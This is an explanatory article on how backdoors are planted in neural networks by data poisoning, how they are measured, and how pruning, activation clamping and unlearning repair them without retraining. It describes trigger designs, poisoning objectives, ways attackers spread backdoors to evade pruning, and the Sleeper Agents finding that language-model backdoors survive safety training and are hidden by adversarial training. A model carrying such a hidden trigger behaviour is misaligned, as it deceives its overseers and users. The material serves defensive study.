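# How backdoors are represented inside neural networks, and how to repair them without full retraining

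## What a backdoor is and what it means to repair one

A backdoor is a behaviour hidden in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model then produces an output that an attacker chose in advance. On other inputs it works as its users expect, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. The attacker usually plants the backdoor by poisoning the training data with examples that pair the trigger with the chosen output. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020), a survey of such attacks, lists cases in text classification, malware detection, biometric systems and game-playing agents.

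The best-known image example comes from *BadNets* (2017), by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg. They trained a detector of US traffic signs on photographs that included stop signs with a small sticker, mislabeled as speed-limit signs. The detector classified ordinary signs about as well as one trained on clean data, but it classified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. They then put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it, and the detector labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

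*Backdoor Learning for NLP* (Omar, 2023) describes an experiment in which Azizi and colleagues poisoned a sentiment classifier built on the language model BERT. They inserted the word "screenplay" into some of the negative film reviews in the training set and relabelled those reviews as positive. The trained classifier labelled one scathing review negative with 91% confidence, but labelled it positive with 95% confidence when "screenplay" was added to the middle of the sentence.

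A trigger can be a change in spelling, punctuation or style, as well as a particular word or patch. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives examples that include a missing letter, exclamation marks in place of full stops, and a whole question rewritten in mock-Elizabethan English. A repair method that searches for a fixed word or a small patch cannot find a trigger that is a style.

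### One model, two behaviours

Poisoning works by giving training two goals at once. Write $f_\theta$ for a model with weights $\theta$, $T(x)$ for the input $x$ with the trigger added, $y$ for the correct label, $t$ for the attacker's label and $\ell$ for the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the label it was given. With $n$ clean and $m$ poisoned examples, training minimises

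$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell\big(f_\theta(T(x_j)),t\big).$$

The first term rewards correct answers on clean data, the second rewards the attacker's answer on triggered data, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. Omar writes the objective as two sums with no explicit weight. Dividing those sums by $n$ gives $\lambda=m/n$, so an attacker who controls only the data still sets the weight through the amount of poison. Gu and colleagues saw the trade-off in a handwritten-digit classifier, where errors on triggered images fell and errors on clean images rose as the share of poisoned images increased. The attack already succeeded when 10% of the training set was poisoned.

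A model can satisfy both terms because they concern different inputs. They would conflict only if the same input could count as both clean and triggered. That could not happen in the digit experiment, because the trigger was a bright mark in a corner that is dark in every ordinary image. Two networks could handle the two tasks separately, one reading digits and one detecting the trigger, with a switch choosing between their outputs, but the attacker can't build this because the user specifies the architecture. Gu and colleagues showed that a single standard network can do both. They trained 90 versions, each made to misread one particular digit as another. Clean error rose by at most 0.17 percentage points over a baseline trained without the backdoor, and the attack failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images in any version.

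The second behaviour is also easy to learn. Goldblum and colleagues explain that the content of a mislabelled poisoned image doesn't match its label, so the trigger is the only feature that predicts the label.

### Measuring a backdoor

Three quantities describe a backdoored model and any attempt to fix it. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model classifies correctly, $\Pr[f_\theta(x)=y]$. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output, $\Pr[f_\theta(T(x))=t]$. Recovered accuracy is the share of triggered inputs that the model classifies correctly, $\Pr[f_\theta(T(x))=y]$.

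An invented test set contains 100 traffic signs: 40 stop signs, 40 warning signs and 20 speed-limit signs. The attacker wants the network to read every sign as "speed limit". The tester measures clean accuracy on all 100 signs. For the other two measures, the tester puts the sticker on the 80 signs that are not speed-limit signs.

| Model | Clean signs read correctly | Stickered signs read as "speed limit" | Stickered signs read correctly |
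|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 95 of 100 (clean accuracy 95%) | 72 of 80 (ASR 90%) | 6 of 80 (recovered accuracy 7.5%) |
| After a repair | 94 of 100 (clean accuracy 94%) | 4 of 80 (ASR 5%) | 44 of 80 (recovered accuracy 55%) |

After the repair, the model almost never produces the attacker's output, but it still misclassifies 32 stickered signs, confusing stop signs with warning signs. These errors don't count towards ASR, so measuring ASR alone would miss them.

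The choice to leave out the 20 speed-limit signs affects the measured ASR. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines ASR over the whole test set, so a stickered speed-limit sign that the model reads correctly counts as a success for the attacker. If the repaired model reads 19 of those 20 signs correctly, its ASR is 23% instead of 5%, although the backdoor is no stronger.

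Average clean accuracy can fall only slightly even when accuracy on one class falls a lot. In the traffic-sign experiment, Gu and colleagues also tested a sticker of a bomb as the trigger. The backdoored detector's average clean accuracy was 87.1%, compared with 90.0% for the detector trained on clean data, but its accuracy on clean speed-limit signs was 76.3%, compared with 88.3%.

### Full retraining and who can afford it

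Full retraining, the baseline for other repairs, means removing the poisoned examples from the data and training a new model from scratch. The new model never sees the trigger paired with the attacker's label, so it has no chance to learn the pairing. Full retraining requires the original training data, a way to find the poisoned examples in it, and enough computing power to repeat the training.

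Poisoned examples often stand apart from the rest of the training set in a network's internal representation, and Goldblum and colleagues describe methods that can sometimes find them by looking for these outliers. These methods need the training set, though, and some attackers give poisoned examples plausible labels so that they blend in. Other attackers tamper with the weights of a finished model instead of the training data. Abbasi and colleagues note that the data may then carry no clear signature of the attack.

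Someone who downloads a model usually has none of the three. Zhou and colleagues describe it as common for practitioners to download an open language model and fine-tune it, that is, train it a little further for their own purpose. Practitioners do this to avoid the cost of the original training. Often they cannot confirm that they have the file the developer uploaded. When Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular repository of image models, they found 22 linked entries with no checksum to verify the download. One well-liked model had a checksum that did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments under it mentioned the mismatch.

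A user who wants to repair a model starts with its weights and perhaps a few hundred trustworthy examples. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) uses "repair" for defences that modify an already trained model and require no control over how it was trained.

### Why ordinary further training is not a reliable remedy

The easiest repair to try is to keep training the model on clean data and hope that it stops responding to the trigger. Whether this works depends on which parts of the network the new training changes.

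A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron outputs a single number, called its activation. Layer $i$ multiplies the activations of the layer below by weights $w_i$, adds constants $b_i$ and applies a simple non-linear function $\phi$, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Its activations are therefore $a_i=\phi(w_i a_{i-1}+b_i)$. Image classifiers mostly use convolutional layers, in which a small filter of weights slides across the image. The neurons that share a filter form a channel, which responds to the same visual feature wherever it occurs.

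Gu and colleagues tested in 2017 whether a backdoor survives when a user adapts a model to a new task. They took a backdoored detector of US signs and adapted it to Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. Following common practice, they kept the convolutional layers unchanged, replaced the final fully connected layers and trained those from scratch on clean Swedish photographs, with five sign categories instead of the original three. For comparison, they adapted a US detector without a backdoor in the same way. The attacker in this experiment only wanted the detector to be wrong when the sticker was present, so they measured accuracy on signs with the sticker.

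| Swedish detector built from | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on stickered signs |
|---|---|---|
| Honest US detector | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored US detector | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored US detector, trigger neurons amplified twentyfold | 68.3% | 45.1% |

The sticker lowered the accuracy of the detector without a backdoor by 2.5 points and that of the backdoored one by 13.3. The backdoored detector was slightly better on clean signs, so the user would have had no reason to suspect it. The 25% drop in the paper's abstract is larger and matches the last row, where the attacker had strengthened the neurons that respond to the trigger before releasing the model.

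The experiment shows less than its reputation suggests, because the user never changed the convolutional layers, which contained the trigger detector. Goldblum and colleagues report that when users fine-tune the entire network, the embedded backdoor is "virtually eliminated", at least for the basic attacks of that period. Attackers adapted, and Zhou and colleagues describe an attack on language models that places the backdoor deeper because fine-tuning mainly changes the top layers.

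Further training on clean examples is an unreliable way to remove a backdoor. It acts only on the first term of the poisoning objective, which is already low, and doesn't directly train the network's behavior on triggered inputs. If a neuron outputs zero on every clean input, its outgoing weights don't change because their updates are proportional to its activation, and its incoming weights don't change because $\phi$ is flat there. Clean training therefore leaves the neuron as the attacker made it, unless the procedure also shrinks all weights a little at each step. Real backdoors are rarely so separate from the rest of the network, which is presumably why full fine-tuning disrupted the early ones.

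With language models, the question became whether safety training, the further training developers use to make a model behave acceptably, would remove a backdoor as a side effect. The standard reference is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), from the AI company Anthropic. As Zhou and colleagues summarise it, backdoors persisted through supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates examples of good answers, and through reinforcement learning, where it receives rewards for good answers. They also persisted through adversarial training, where testers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and developers train the model against them. Adversarial training hid the backdoor without removing it. This result is more worrying for a defender, because the model then looks safer on every prompt the testers thought of but still responds to the real trigger as before.

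Yet the same survey lists extra training on clean data as an effective way to repair a model. Both statements can be true if they concern different backdoors, but a defender who does not know which kind is present cannot rely on extra training to remove it.

### Looking inside the model

Gu and colleagues ended by calling for tools to inspect and verify networks, like those programmers use to debug software. They expected this to be hard, because a trained network's behaviour is difficult to explain, and suggested starting with the parts that never activate during validation. They had reason for optimism because they had noticed groups of neurons in the traffic-sign detector that fired only when the sticker was present.

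Later work developed this call into a research programme. Goldblum and colleagues describe a class of methods that "removes backdoors from an already trained model without re-training the model from scratch". Abbasi and colleagues treat repair as a separate goal, to "remove or mitigate the backdoor while retaining utility", and include "model surgery" among the means. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) studies "how varying backdoor attacks are represented inside ViTs", a kind of image model, and tests its explanation by using it to remove the backdoor.

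Vision transformers and nearly all current language models use the transformer architecture. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image, and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Every layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it, so the final vector is the sum of the initial vector and all the layers' outputs. These outputs come from attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Attention heads move information between positions, for instance from the token "screenplay" to the last token, where the model makes its prediction. MLP layers contain ordinary neurons and process each position separately.

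Two experimental procedures show which of these parts a backdoor depends on. The simpler is ablation. The experimenter fixes one component's output at zero or at its average value, then measures ASR again on triggered inputs. If ASR drops sharply while clean accuracy stays about the same, the backdoor needed that component and the ordinary task did not. The average is often the safer replacement because later layers may never receive a zero in normal operation, in which case zeroing the output can cause damage that has little to do with the trigger. Ablation can also miss components that carry the trigger's signal, because if either of two attention heads can carry it alone, removing just one changes nothing.

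Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another instead of deleting them. The experimenter runs the model on a triggered input and stores its activations, then runs it on the matching clean input and substitutes the stored activation at one component. If the model now produces the attacker's output without a trigger in the input, that component carries enough of the signal to set off the backdoor. Patching from the clean run into the triggered one tests whether the clean activation restores the correct answer.

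In the film-review example, the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.09 on the clean review and 0.95 on the triggered one. Suppose that patching one attention head into the clean run raises the probability to 0.52. The head then accounts for $(0.52-0.09)/(0.95-0.09)=0.5$, or half of the trigger's effect. Inserting "screenplay" shifts every later word, so positions in the two runs no longer correspond. Adding a harmless word of the same token length to the clean review realigns them.

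### Three kinds of repair

Repairs differ in what they change, and therefore in what the defender must already possess.

Some repairs intervene while the model runs and leave the weights alone. Abbasi and colleagues describe a method called BadActs, which learns the range of activations that clean inputs produce and pushes suspicious activations back into that range. This kind of repair is easy to undo if it does harm, but the backdoor stays in the weights and works again whenever someone runs the model without the added step.

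Other repairs edit the weights without training. Pruning, the oldest example, amounts to a permanent ablation. The defender deletes the neurons that clean inputs hardly activate, on the theory that the backdoor occupies them. A defender who has a trustworthy earlier version of the model can also average its weights with those of the suspect model.

The remaining option is brief further training that targets the backdoor more precisely than ordinary fine-tuning does. In backdoor unlearning, the defender adds the trigger to clean inputs, keeps the correct labels and trains the model on these examples to ignore the trigger. Clean data alone lack this training signal because they do not contain the trigger. The defender therefore needs the trigger or a good enough reconstruction of it.

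| Repair | What changes | Trigger needed? | Clean data needed? | Reference model needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push activations back into their clean range | Activations during a run | No | Yes, a small set | No |
| Prune neurons that are inactive on clean inputs | Weights, no training | No | Yes | No |
| Average with clean earlier weights | Weights, no training | No | Not for the averaging itself | Yes |
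| Fine-tune on clean data | Weights, by training | No | Yes | No |
| Backdoor unlearning | Weights, by training | Yes, or a reconstruction | Yes | No |

In practice, defenders combine these methods. Goldblum and colleagues report that pruning alone could not remove backdoors without a serious loss of performance, but pruning followed by fine-tuning could, even when the attacker had anticipated the pruning. Weight averaging is also usually followed by fine-tuning. In Fine-mixing, a method Zhou and colleagues describe, the defender first mixes in the clean weights and then trains the resulting model on clean data.

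The most common requirement is clean data, and the amount matters too. Goldblum and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on a small set can noticeably damage the model's ordinary performance, and list the need for a clean dataset among the obstacles to practical defence.

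## Backdoor neurons in image classifiers and how they are pruned

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) followed up the *BadNets* observation of neurons that fired only on stickered signs. They trained a network to recognise 1,283 people, with a particular pair of sunglasses as the trigger. They superimposed the glasses on the faces of 180 people in the training set and relabelled those photographs as one target person. The network had a clean accuracy of 97.8% and an ASR of 100%.

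They then averaged the activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, separately for clean faces and faces with the glasses. Some neurons that stayed near zero on clean faces were strongly active on faces with the glasses. Liu and colleagues call these backdoor neurons, and they also found them in a speech-recognition network. In this literature, "pruning a neuron" of a convolutional layer usually means deleting a whole channel, so "unit" here means either a neuron or a channel.

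A defender could delete such units at little cost to clean accuracy, but has to find them without knowing the trigger.

### Measuring how a unit responds to the trigger

Anyone who has the trigger can measure each unit's response to it directly. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, call this measurement the trigger-activated change (TAC). Write $F_k^{(l)}(x)$ for the output of channel $k$ in layer $l$ on image $x$, which is a grid of activations called a feature map. Over a set $D$ of test images,

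$$\mathrm{TAC}_k^{(l)}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big\|F_k^{(l)}(T(x))-F_k^{(l)}(x)\big\|_2 .$$

The double bars denote the length of the difference, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Here is the calculation for two invented channels whose feature maps have four cells, with a test set of two images.

| Channel | Image | Clean map | Triggered map | Length of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
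| A | 1 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 3, 4) | 5 |
| A | 2 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 6, 8) | 10 |
| B | 1 | (2, 5, 1, 3) | (2, 5, 1, 4) | 1 |
| B | 2 | (4, 0, 2, 2) | (4, 0, 2, 2) | 0 |

Channel A has a TAC of $(5+10)/2=7.5$, and channel B has a TAC of $(1+0)/2=0.5$. Deleting A blocks the trigger's signal and changes nothing on the two clean images, while deleting B removes an ordinary feature and leaves the backdoor in place.

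Zheng and colleagues' trigger-activated change (TAC) measures the size of the change in a channel's activation but not its sign, so a channel that the trigger silences also gets a high TAC. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) keeps the sign, which separates units that the trigger switches on from units that it suppresses.

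Zheng and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They used a small patch as the trigger and measured TAC in the trained network. In some layers, a few channels had a far higher TAC than the rest, which is the pattern pruning depends on.

A defender who doesn't have the trigger cannot compute TAC, so every pruning method instead uses a score that needs only clean images or the weights. Each score is based on an assumption about how backdoor units differ from other units.

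### Pruning units that are silent on clean images

Fine-Pruning, the method of Liu and colleagues, is based on the observation from the face-recognition experiment that backdoor units are dormant on clean data. The defender runs clean validation images through the network and records the average activation of every unit in the last convolutional layer. The defender then deletes units one by one, starting with the least active, and checks clean accuracy after each deletion. Pruning stops when accuracy has fallen by a set amount, which was about four percentage points in the experiments.

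The first units pruned respond to neither clean nor triggered images, so removing them has no effect. ASR then drops sharply when pruning reaches the backdoor units, after between 68% and 82% of the layer's units have been removed. Clean accuracy begins to fall only later. The defender can't observe the drop in ASR, so has to keep pruning until clean accuracy falls. Pruning alone reduced ASR from 99% to 0% on faces, from 77% to 13% on speech and from 98% to 35% on traffic signs.

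After pruning, brief fine-tuning on clean data repairs the damage to clean accuracy. Fine-tuning alone would leave dormant units almost unchanged, but pruning has already removed them.

| Network | Poisoned data | ASR, no repair | ASR, fine-tuning only | ASR, Fine-Pruning | Clean accuracy, before and after Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Photographs of 180 of 1,283 people | 100% | 0% | 0% | 97.8%, 97.8% |
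| Spoken digits | 300 samples added to 3,000 | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% | 99.0%, 98.8% |
| Traffic signs | A triggered copy of every training image | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% | 84.9%, 87.3% |

The traffic-sign attack was meant to cause any misclassification, and Liu and colleagues defined its ASR as the proportion of clean accuracy lost when the sticker is present. After Fine-Pruning, the detector therefore kept about 71% of its clean accuracy on stickered signs. The method needs a clean dataset for both pruning and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the speech network took less than an hour, whereas training that architecture from scratch can take more than six days.

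Dormancy proved to be an unreliable sign of other backdoors. A neuron may be inactive on clean images because it does nothing, and a backdoor neuron may be moderately active on them. *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation* (2024) describes a backdoored model in which Fine-Pruning removed 88 dormant neurons from the last convolutional layer, none of which was a likely backdoor neuron.

### Pruning units that are easy to provoke

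In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) took one clean and two backdoored ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10 and searched for small changes to the units' weights and biases that would cause the most errors on clean images. For changes of the same size, the backdoored networks made more errors than the clean one. Most of the backdoored networks' wrong answers were the attacker's class, although no image contained a trigger.

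For example, suppose the weighted sum of a unit's inputs on a clean image is 2.0 and its bias is −2.1. The total is −0.1, so the unit outputs zero. Multiplying its weights by 1.4 and its bias by 0.6 raises the total to $2.8-1.26=1.54$, and the unit fires as it would if the trigger were present.

Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) searches for a set of deletions after which no such change does much harm. It solves

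$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha\,L(m\odot w,\,b)+(1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\xi\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n}L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big].$$

The network has $n$ units, with weights $w$ and biases $b$. The mask $m$ holds one number for each unit, where 1 keeps the unit and 0 deletes its weights. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies all of a unit's weights, or its bias, by that unit's number. $L$ is the average loss on the defender's clean images. The vectors $\delta$ and $\xi$ hold the relative changes to each unit's weights and bias, and the budget $\epsilon$ limits their size. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, balances the two terms.

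The first term is lower when the mask preserves clean accuracy. In the second term, the inner maximum finds the most harmful change within the budget, and the mask has to keep the loss low despite that change. If the hypothetical unit's mask is 0, the same change gives $0.4\times2.0-1.26=-0.46$, so the unit stays inactive. A mask value near 0 on a unit that such changes easily activate therefore lowers the second term, and the first term hardly rises if clean images don't need the unit.

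The algorithm starts with every mask value at 1. In each round it draws random values for $\delta$ and $\xi$, moves them one gradient step to raise the loss, and clips them to the budget. It then moves the mask one step to lower the whole objective and clips it to between 0 and 1. After 2,000 rounds Wu and Wang deleted every unit whose mask value was below 0.2. They used $\alpha=0.2$ and $\epsilon=0.4$ and did no fine-tuning afterwards. A ResNet-18 has 11 million weights but only 4,810 units, so the mask has few enough values that a small clean set can determine them.

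Wu and Wang tested ANP on CIFAR-10 with 500 clean images, 1% of the training set, against six attacks in their original configurations. Average ASR fell from 97.6% to 1.2%, while average clean accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points. Fine-Pruning with the same 500 images left an average ASR of 21%. Backdoor units need not be in the last layer, and ANP can also prune every layer. In a small network for handwritten digits, deleting two units in the second layer reduced ASR to 0.43%. Deleting 150 units in the fully connected layer left it at 4.42% and reduced clean accuracy more.

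The weak point is the search for the most harmful change. Against a trigger blended into the whole image, Wu and Wang varied the budget and the number of gradient steps per round:

| Budget $\epsilon$ | ASR with 1 step | ASR with 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65.2% | 0.9% |
| 0.4 | 0.5% | 31.3% |

A search that is too weak misses backdoor units, while one that is too strong also affects ordinary units, so the mask no longer separates the two. Clean accuracy stayed between 92.7% and 94.3% in all four cases, so a defender could not have used it to tell which setting had worked. Wu and Wang suggest tuning the settings on a known attack and reusing them on the suspect model, which assumes that the two backdoors behave alike.

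### Scoring channels from the weights alone

ANP measures how much a change to a unit affects the network's output. Zheng and colleagues instead looked at how much a change to the image can affect a unit. A trigger is typically a small change to the image that produces a large change in a backdoor channel, so they inferred that such a channel should have a high Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in its input.

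The exact constant is hard to compute, but the weights give an upper bound:

$$\|F_k^{(l)}\|_{\mathrm{Lip}}\le\|w_k^{(l)}\|_2\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma\big(W^{(i)}\big).$$

Here $w_k^{(l)}$ contains the weights of channel $k$ in layer $l$, $W^{(i)}$ is the weight matrix of an earlier layer $i$, and $\sigma$ is the spectral norm, the greatest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The product over earlier layers is the same for every channel in a layer, so it does not affect comparisons within that layer.

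Channel Lipschitz pruning works layer by layer. It merges each convolution with the normalisation step that follows it, arranges each channel's weights as a matrix, and uses the matrix's spectral norm as the channel's score. It then deletes every channel whose score is more than $u$ standard deviations above the layer's mean. If the scores in a layer average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and $u=3$, the cut-off is 1.6. The procedure needs no images, and it took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor.

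With 10% of the training data poisoned, Zheng and colleagues reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) over seven attacks on CIFAR-10 from 98.7% to 2.8%, while clean accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, they reduced average ASR from 97.5% to 1.9%, and clean accuracy fell by one point.

In the patch-trigger network, channels with a high TAC usually had a high bound too, which supports the premise. But the bound describes the largest response the weights permit to any change in the image, and an ordinary channel can be just as sensitive. The rule could also miss a backdoor that slightly raised the scores of many channels, because this would raise the mean and might leave no channel above the cut-off. The best cut-off varies by architecture. Zheng and colleagues found that $u$ between 3 and 4 suited most of those they tried, but VGG-16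 needed about 9.

Hashemifar, Parsa and Zakeri-Nasrabadi (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoors within Deep Neural Networks in Data-limited Configuration*, argue that data-free methods ignore evidence from activations, and that ANP needs more data than some defenders have. They combine four measures into one score, which ranks a filter as more suspicious if its spectral norm is high, the loss is sensitive to its weights, clean images activate it weakly, and its activations correlate little with those of other filters in the layer. Using only ten clean CIFAR-10 images, they cut ASR by more than 50%, but the repair was partial and clean accuracy fell substantially, by 3 to 7%.

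### Making the network forget its ordinary task

*Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Lyu et al., 2023) assumes that the clean task and the backdoor are largely independent. So if training destroys the network's ability to classify clean images, the backdoor units should remain almost intact and become easier to identify.

Reconstructive Neuron Pruning has three steps. In the first, the defender takes the weights $\theta$ and trains them to make the loss on clean images as large as possible, stopping when accuracy is no better than guessing. This gives damaged weights $\hat\theta$. In the second, the defender freezes the damaged weights and learns a mask with one number per filter that restores clean accuracy as far as it can:

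$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}L\big(m\odot\hat\theta\big).$$

In the last step, the defender prunes the original network by deleting the filters whose mask values have fallen close to zero, stopping before clean accuracy drops too far.

Forgetting can change every weight, but recovery must be limited to turning whole filters down. If recovery could also change every weight, it would put the clean features back, and in the experiments that variant hardly affected the backdoor. Li and colleagues explain the low mask values by saying that recovery reuses backdoor units to make up for lost clean features. They also observed that after forgetting, the network tends to assign every clean image to the attacker's class, which suggests a simpler explanation. A mask that can only weaken filters will restore correct answers fastest by weakening those that push towards that class.

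Li and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500 clean images and twelve attacks, mostly using the settings from the original attack papers. Average ASR fell from 96.3% to 5.0%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.5% to 92.2%. Against the *BadNets* patch trigger, the method deleted 41 units, fewer than 1% of the network's units, and ASR fell from 100% to 0.2%. ANP deleted 94 units for a similar result. Subtler attacks involved more units. Against one that brings the features of triggered and clean images close together, the method deleted 155 units and left an ASR of 1.8%. ANP deleted 199 units, left an ASR of 74.8% and reduced clean accuracy by more than twelve percentage points.

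Li and colleagues report serious limits to their method. It works less well when 1% or less of the training data is poisoned, because the backdoor is then harder to separate from clean features. On light architectures such as EfficientNet, the method reduces clean accuracy too much. Raising the clean set from 1% to 10% of the training data lowered ASR further for most attacks, but for some triggers that cover the whole image, it cut clean accuracy from nearly 90% to below 30%.

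### How the methods fared in later comparisons

These figures reflect the state of the field when they were published, and the researchers who reported them were introducing the method that did best. The table compares average ASR after repair on CIFAR-10 across five evaluations. The evaluations used different sets of attacks, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Evaluation | Fine-Pruning | ANP | Channel Lipschitz pruning | Reconstructive Neuron Pruning |
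|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Wang, 2021 | 21.3% | 1.2% | – | – |
| Zheng and colleagues, 2022 | 39.3% | 18.2% | 2.8% | – |
| Li and colleagues, 2023 | 56.5% | 14.3% | – | 5.0% |
| *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation*, 2024 | 61.0% | 2.5% | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Iwahana and colleagues, 2025 | 19.6% | 49.3% | 29.3% | 62.7% |

The 2024 comparison's results match the original claims for the three newer methods, but the 2025 comparison's results contradict them. Iwahana and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data and gave the defender 5% of the training set, five times as much clean data as Wu and Wang used. They, too, introduced their own method, but it did not rank first on CIFAR-10, so bias in its favour is less likely there.

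The gap appears even when the attacks are the same, so the choice of attacks can't explain it. Against the blended trigger, ANP left an attack success rate of 0.5% in Wu and Wang's test and 91% in Iwahana and colleagues' test. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning left 0.3% in 2023 and 89% in 2025. For a trigger that slightly warps the image, the rate after channel Lipschitz pruning went from 0.6% to 100% in the later test, where clean accuracy was 10%. A ten-class network would get those scores by assigning every image to the attacker's class. The results most likely differ because the methods are sensitive to settings and training details, which the original papers had already shown on a smaller scale.

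Results also vary more between attacks than the averages suggest. In the 2025 comparison, ANP left an ASR below 3% for three of the six attacks on CIFAR-10 and above 91% for the other three. A defender would be left with a backdoor that was either almost gone or almost untouched, and could not tell which from clean accuracy. The ranking of methods also changes with the dataset. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning, the worst of the four on CIFAR-10, was the best on a set of traffic signs, with an average ASR of 14.5%. Channel Lipschitz pruning was the best on Tiny ImageNet at 1.8%, but left 52% on the traffic signs.

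Iwahana and colleagues attribute the problem to the scores, which often disagree with TAC and so lead to pruning the wrong units. Their repair estimates TAC in the layer before the output using only clean images, then fine-tunes the network to resist the estimated change. This worked better than pruning with the same estimate.

Xu, Koffas and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, report more favourable results for pruning. They tested twelve common attacks against seventeen defences, including the four pruning methods, and found that defences that examine the weights easily weaken even attacks with invisible triggers or well-hidden features. These attacks still leave prominent backdoor units. The two papers' findings are compatible if the backdoor units exist but the pruning methods find them only under suitable settings.

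Researchers still use Fine-Pruning and ANP as baselines in 2026, on models very different from those the methods were designed for. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) applies both to the adapter module of models that answer questions about images. It sets ANP's budget to 0.012, about a thirtieth of Wu and Wang's value, and its mask threshold to 0.5 instead of 0.2. A defender who moves to a new architecture has to find suitable values again without a trigger to test them on.

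### When clean and backdoor functions share units

Even with better scores, pruning can damage the network's performance on clean images. A third invented channel has the map (2, 5, 1, 3) on a clean image and (2, 5, 1, 10) on the triggered image. The difference has length 7, so a defender who knew the trigger would identify the channel, but deleting it would also remove a feature that clean images use. This backdoor depends on how strongly the unit fires, which is possible because the usual non-linear function puts no upper limit on activations. Liu and colleagues add that a backdoor could instead suppress units that clean images activate. Pruning can only keep or delete a unit, so it cannot remove the unit's role in the backdoor while preserving its role on clean images.

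Attackers who control the training can make the backdoor share neurons with clean inputs. Liu and colleagues did this in 2018 to test their own defence. In the speech and traffic-sign networks, clean and triggered inputs activated the same 3 to 15% of units in the last convolutional layer, so pruning could not target the backdoor separately. In the face network, clean accuracy had fallen below 23% before ASR began to drop. In the speech network, pruning could still reduce ASR to 13%, but clean accuracy fell by 55% instead of 4%.

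A backdoor can also share units with clean examples without any effort by the attacker. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) studies spiking networks, whose units communicate in discrete pulses, using poisoned examples that keep their correct labels. Pruning the least active units until clean accuracy had fallen by four points left ASR unchanged in three of the test cases. The largest drop in the others was 28 points, with an uncertainty almost as large. The paper's explanation is that the network learned the trigger with units it was already using for clean examples. The test did not include the fine-tuning stage of Fine-Pruning. Correct labels alone don't guarantee sharing, since Wu and Wang reduced the ASR of one such attack on an ordinary image classifier to 4%.

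Clean images activate shared units, so further training on clean images changes their weights, which helps the defender. In the 2018 experiments, Fine-Pruning reduced ASR to 0% on faces and speech and to 37% on traffic signs, even when the attacker had trained the network to share units. Liu and colleagues warned that an attacker might get around this defense by finding weights that already suit clean data so well that fine-tuning barely changes them, and they could not rule out that such weights exist.

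Xu and colleagues later showed that an attacker who controls training can spread a backdoor over units throughout the network, so that no small group stands out. Their attack withstood the four pruning methods and five defences based on fine-tuning better than the twelve common attacks did. Ranking units individually reveals little about such a backdoor, even if the units together still respond to the trigger.

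## Backdoors as directions in a model's activations

Several units together can respond clearly to a trigger even when no single unit does. The invented activations below have two coordinates, and the trigger adds 3 to the first and 4 to the second.

| Image | Clean activation | Triggered activation | Weighted sum, clean | Weighted sum, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, −3) | (7, 1) | 0 | 5 |
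| 2 | (−4, 3) | (−1, 7) | 0 | 5 |

The weighted sum, 0.6 times the first coordinate plus 0.8 times the second, separates clean from triggered images perfectly, but neither coordinate does so alone. For example, the first coordinate is higher on the clean version of image 1 than on the triggered version of image 2. Pruning either coordinate would also discard part of what distinguishes the two clean images from each other.

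The weights (0.6, 0.8) form a vector of length 1, which defines a direction in the space of activations. The weighted sum is the activation's projection onto that direction, or how far the activation extends along it.

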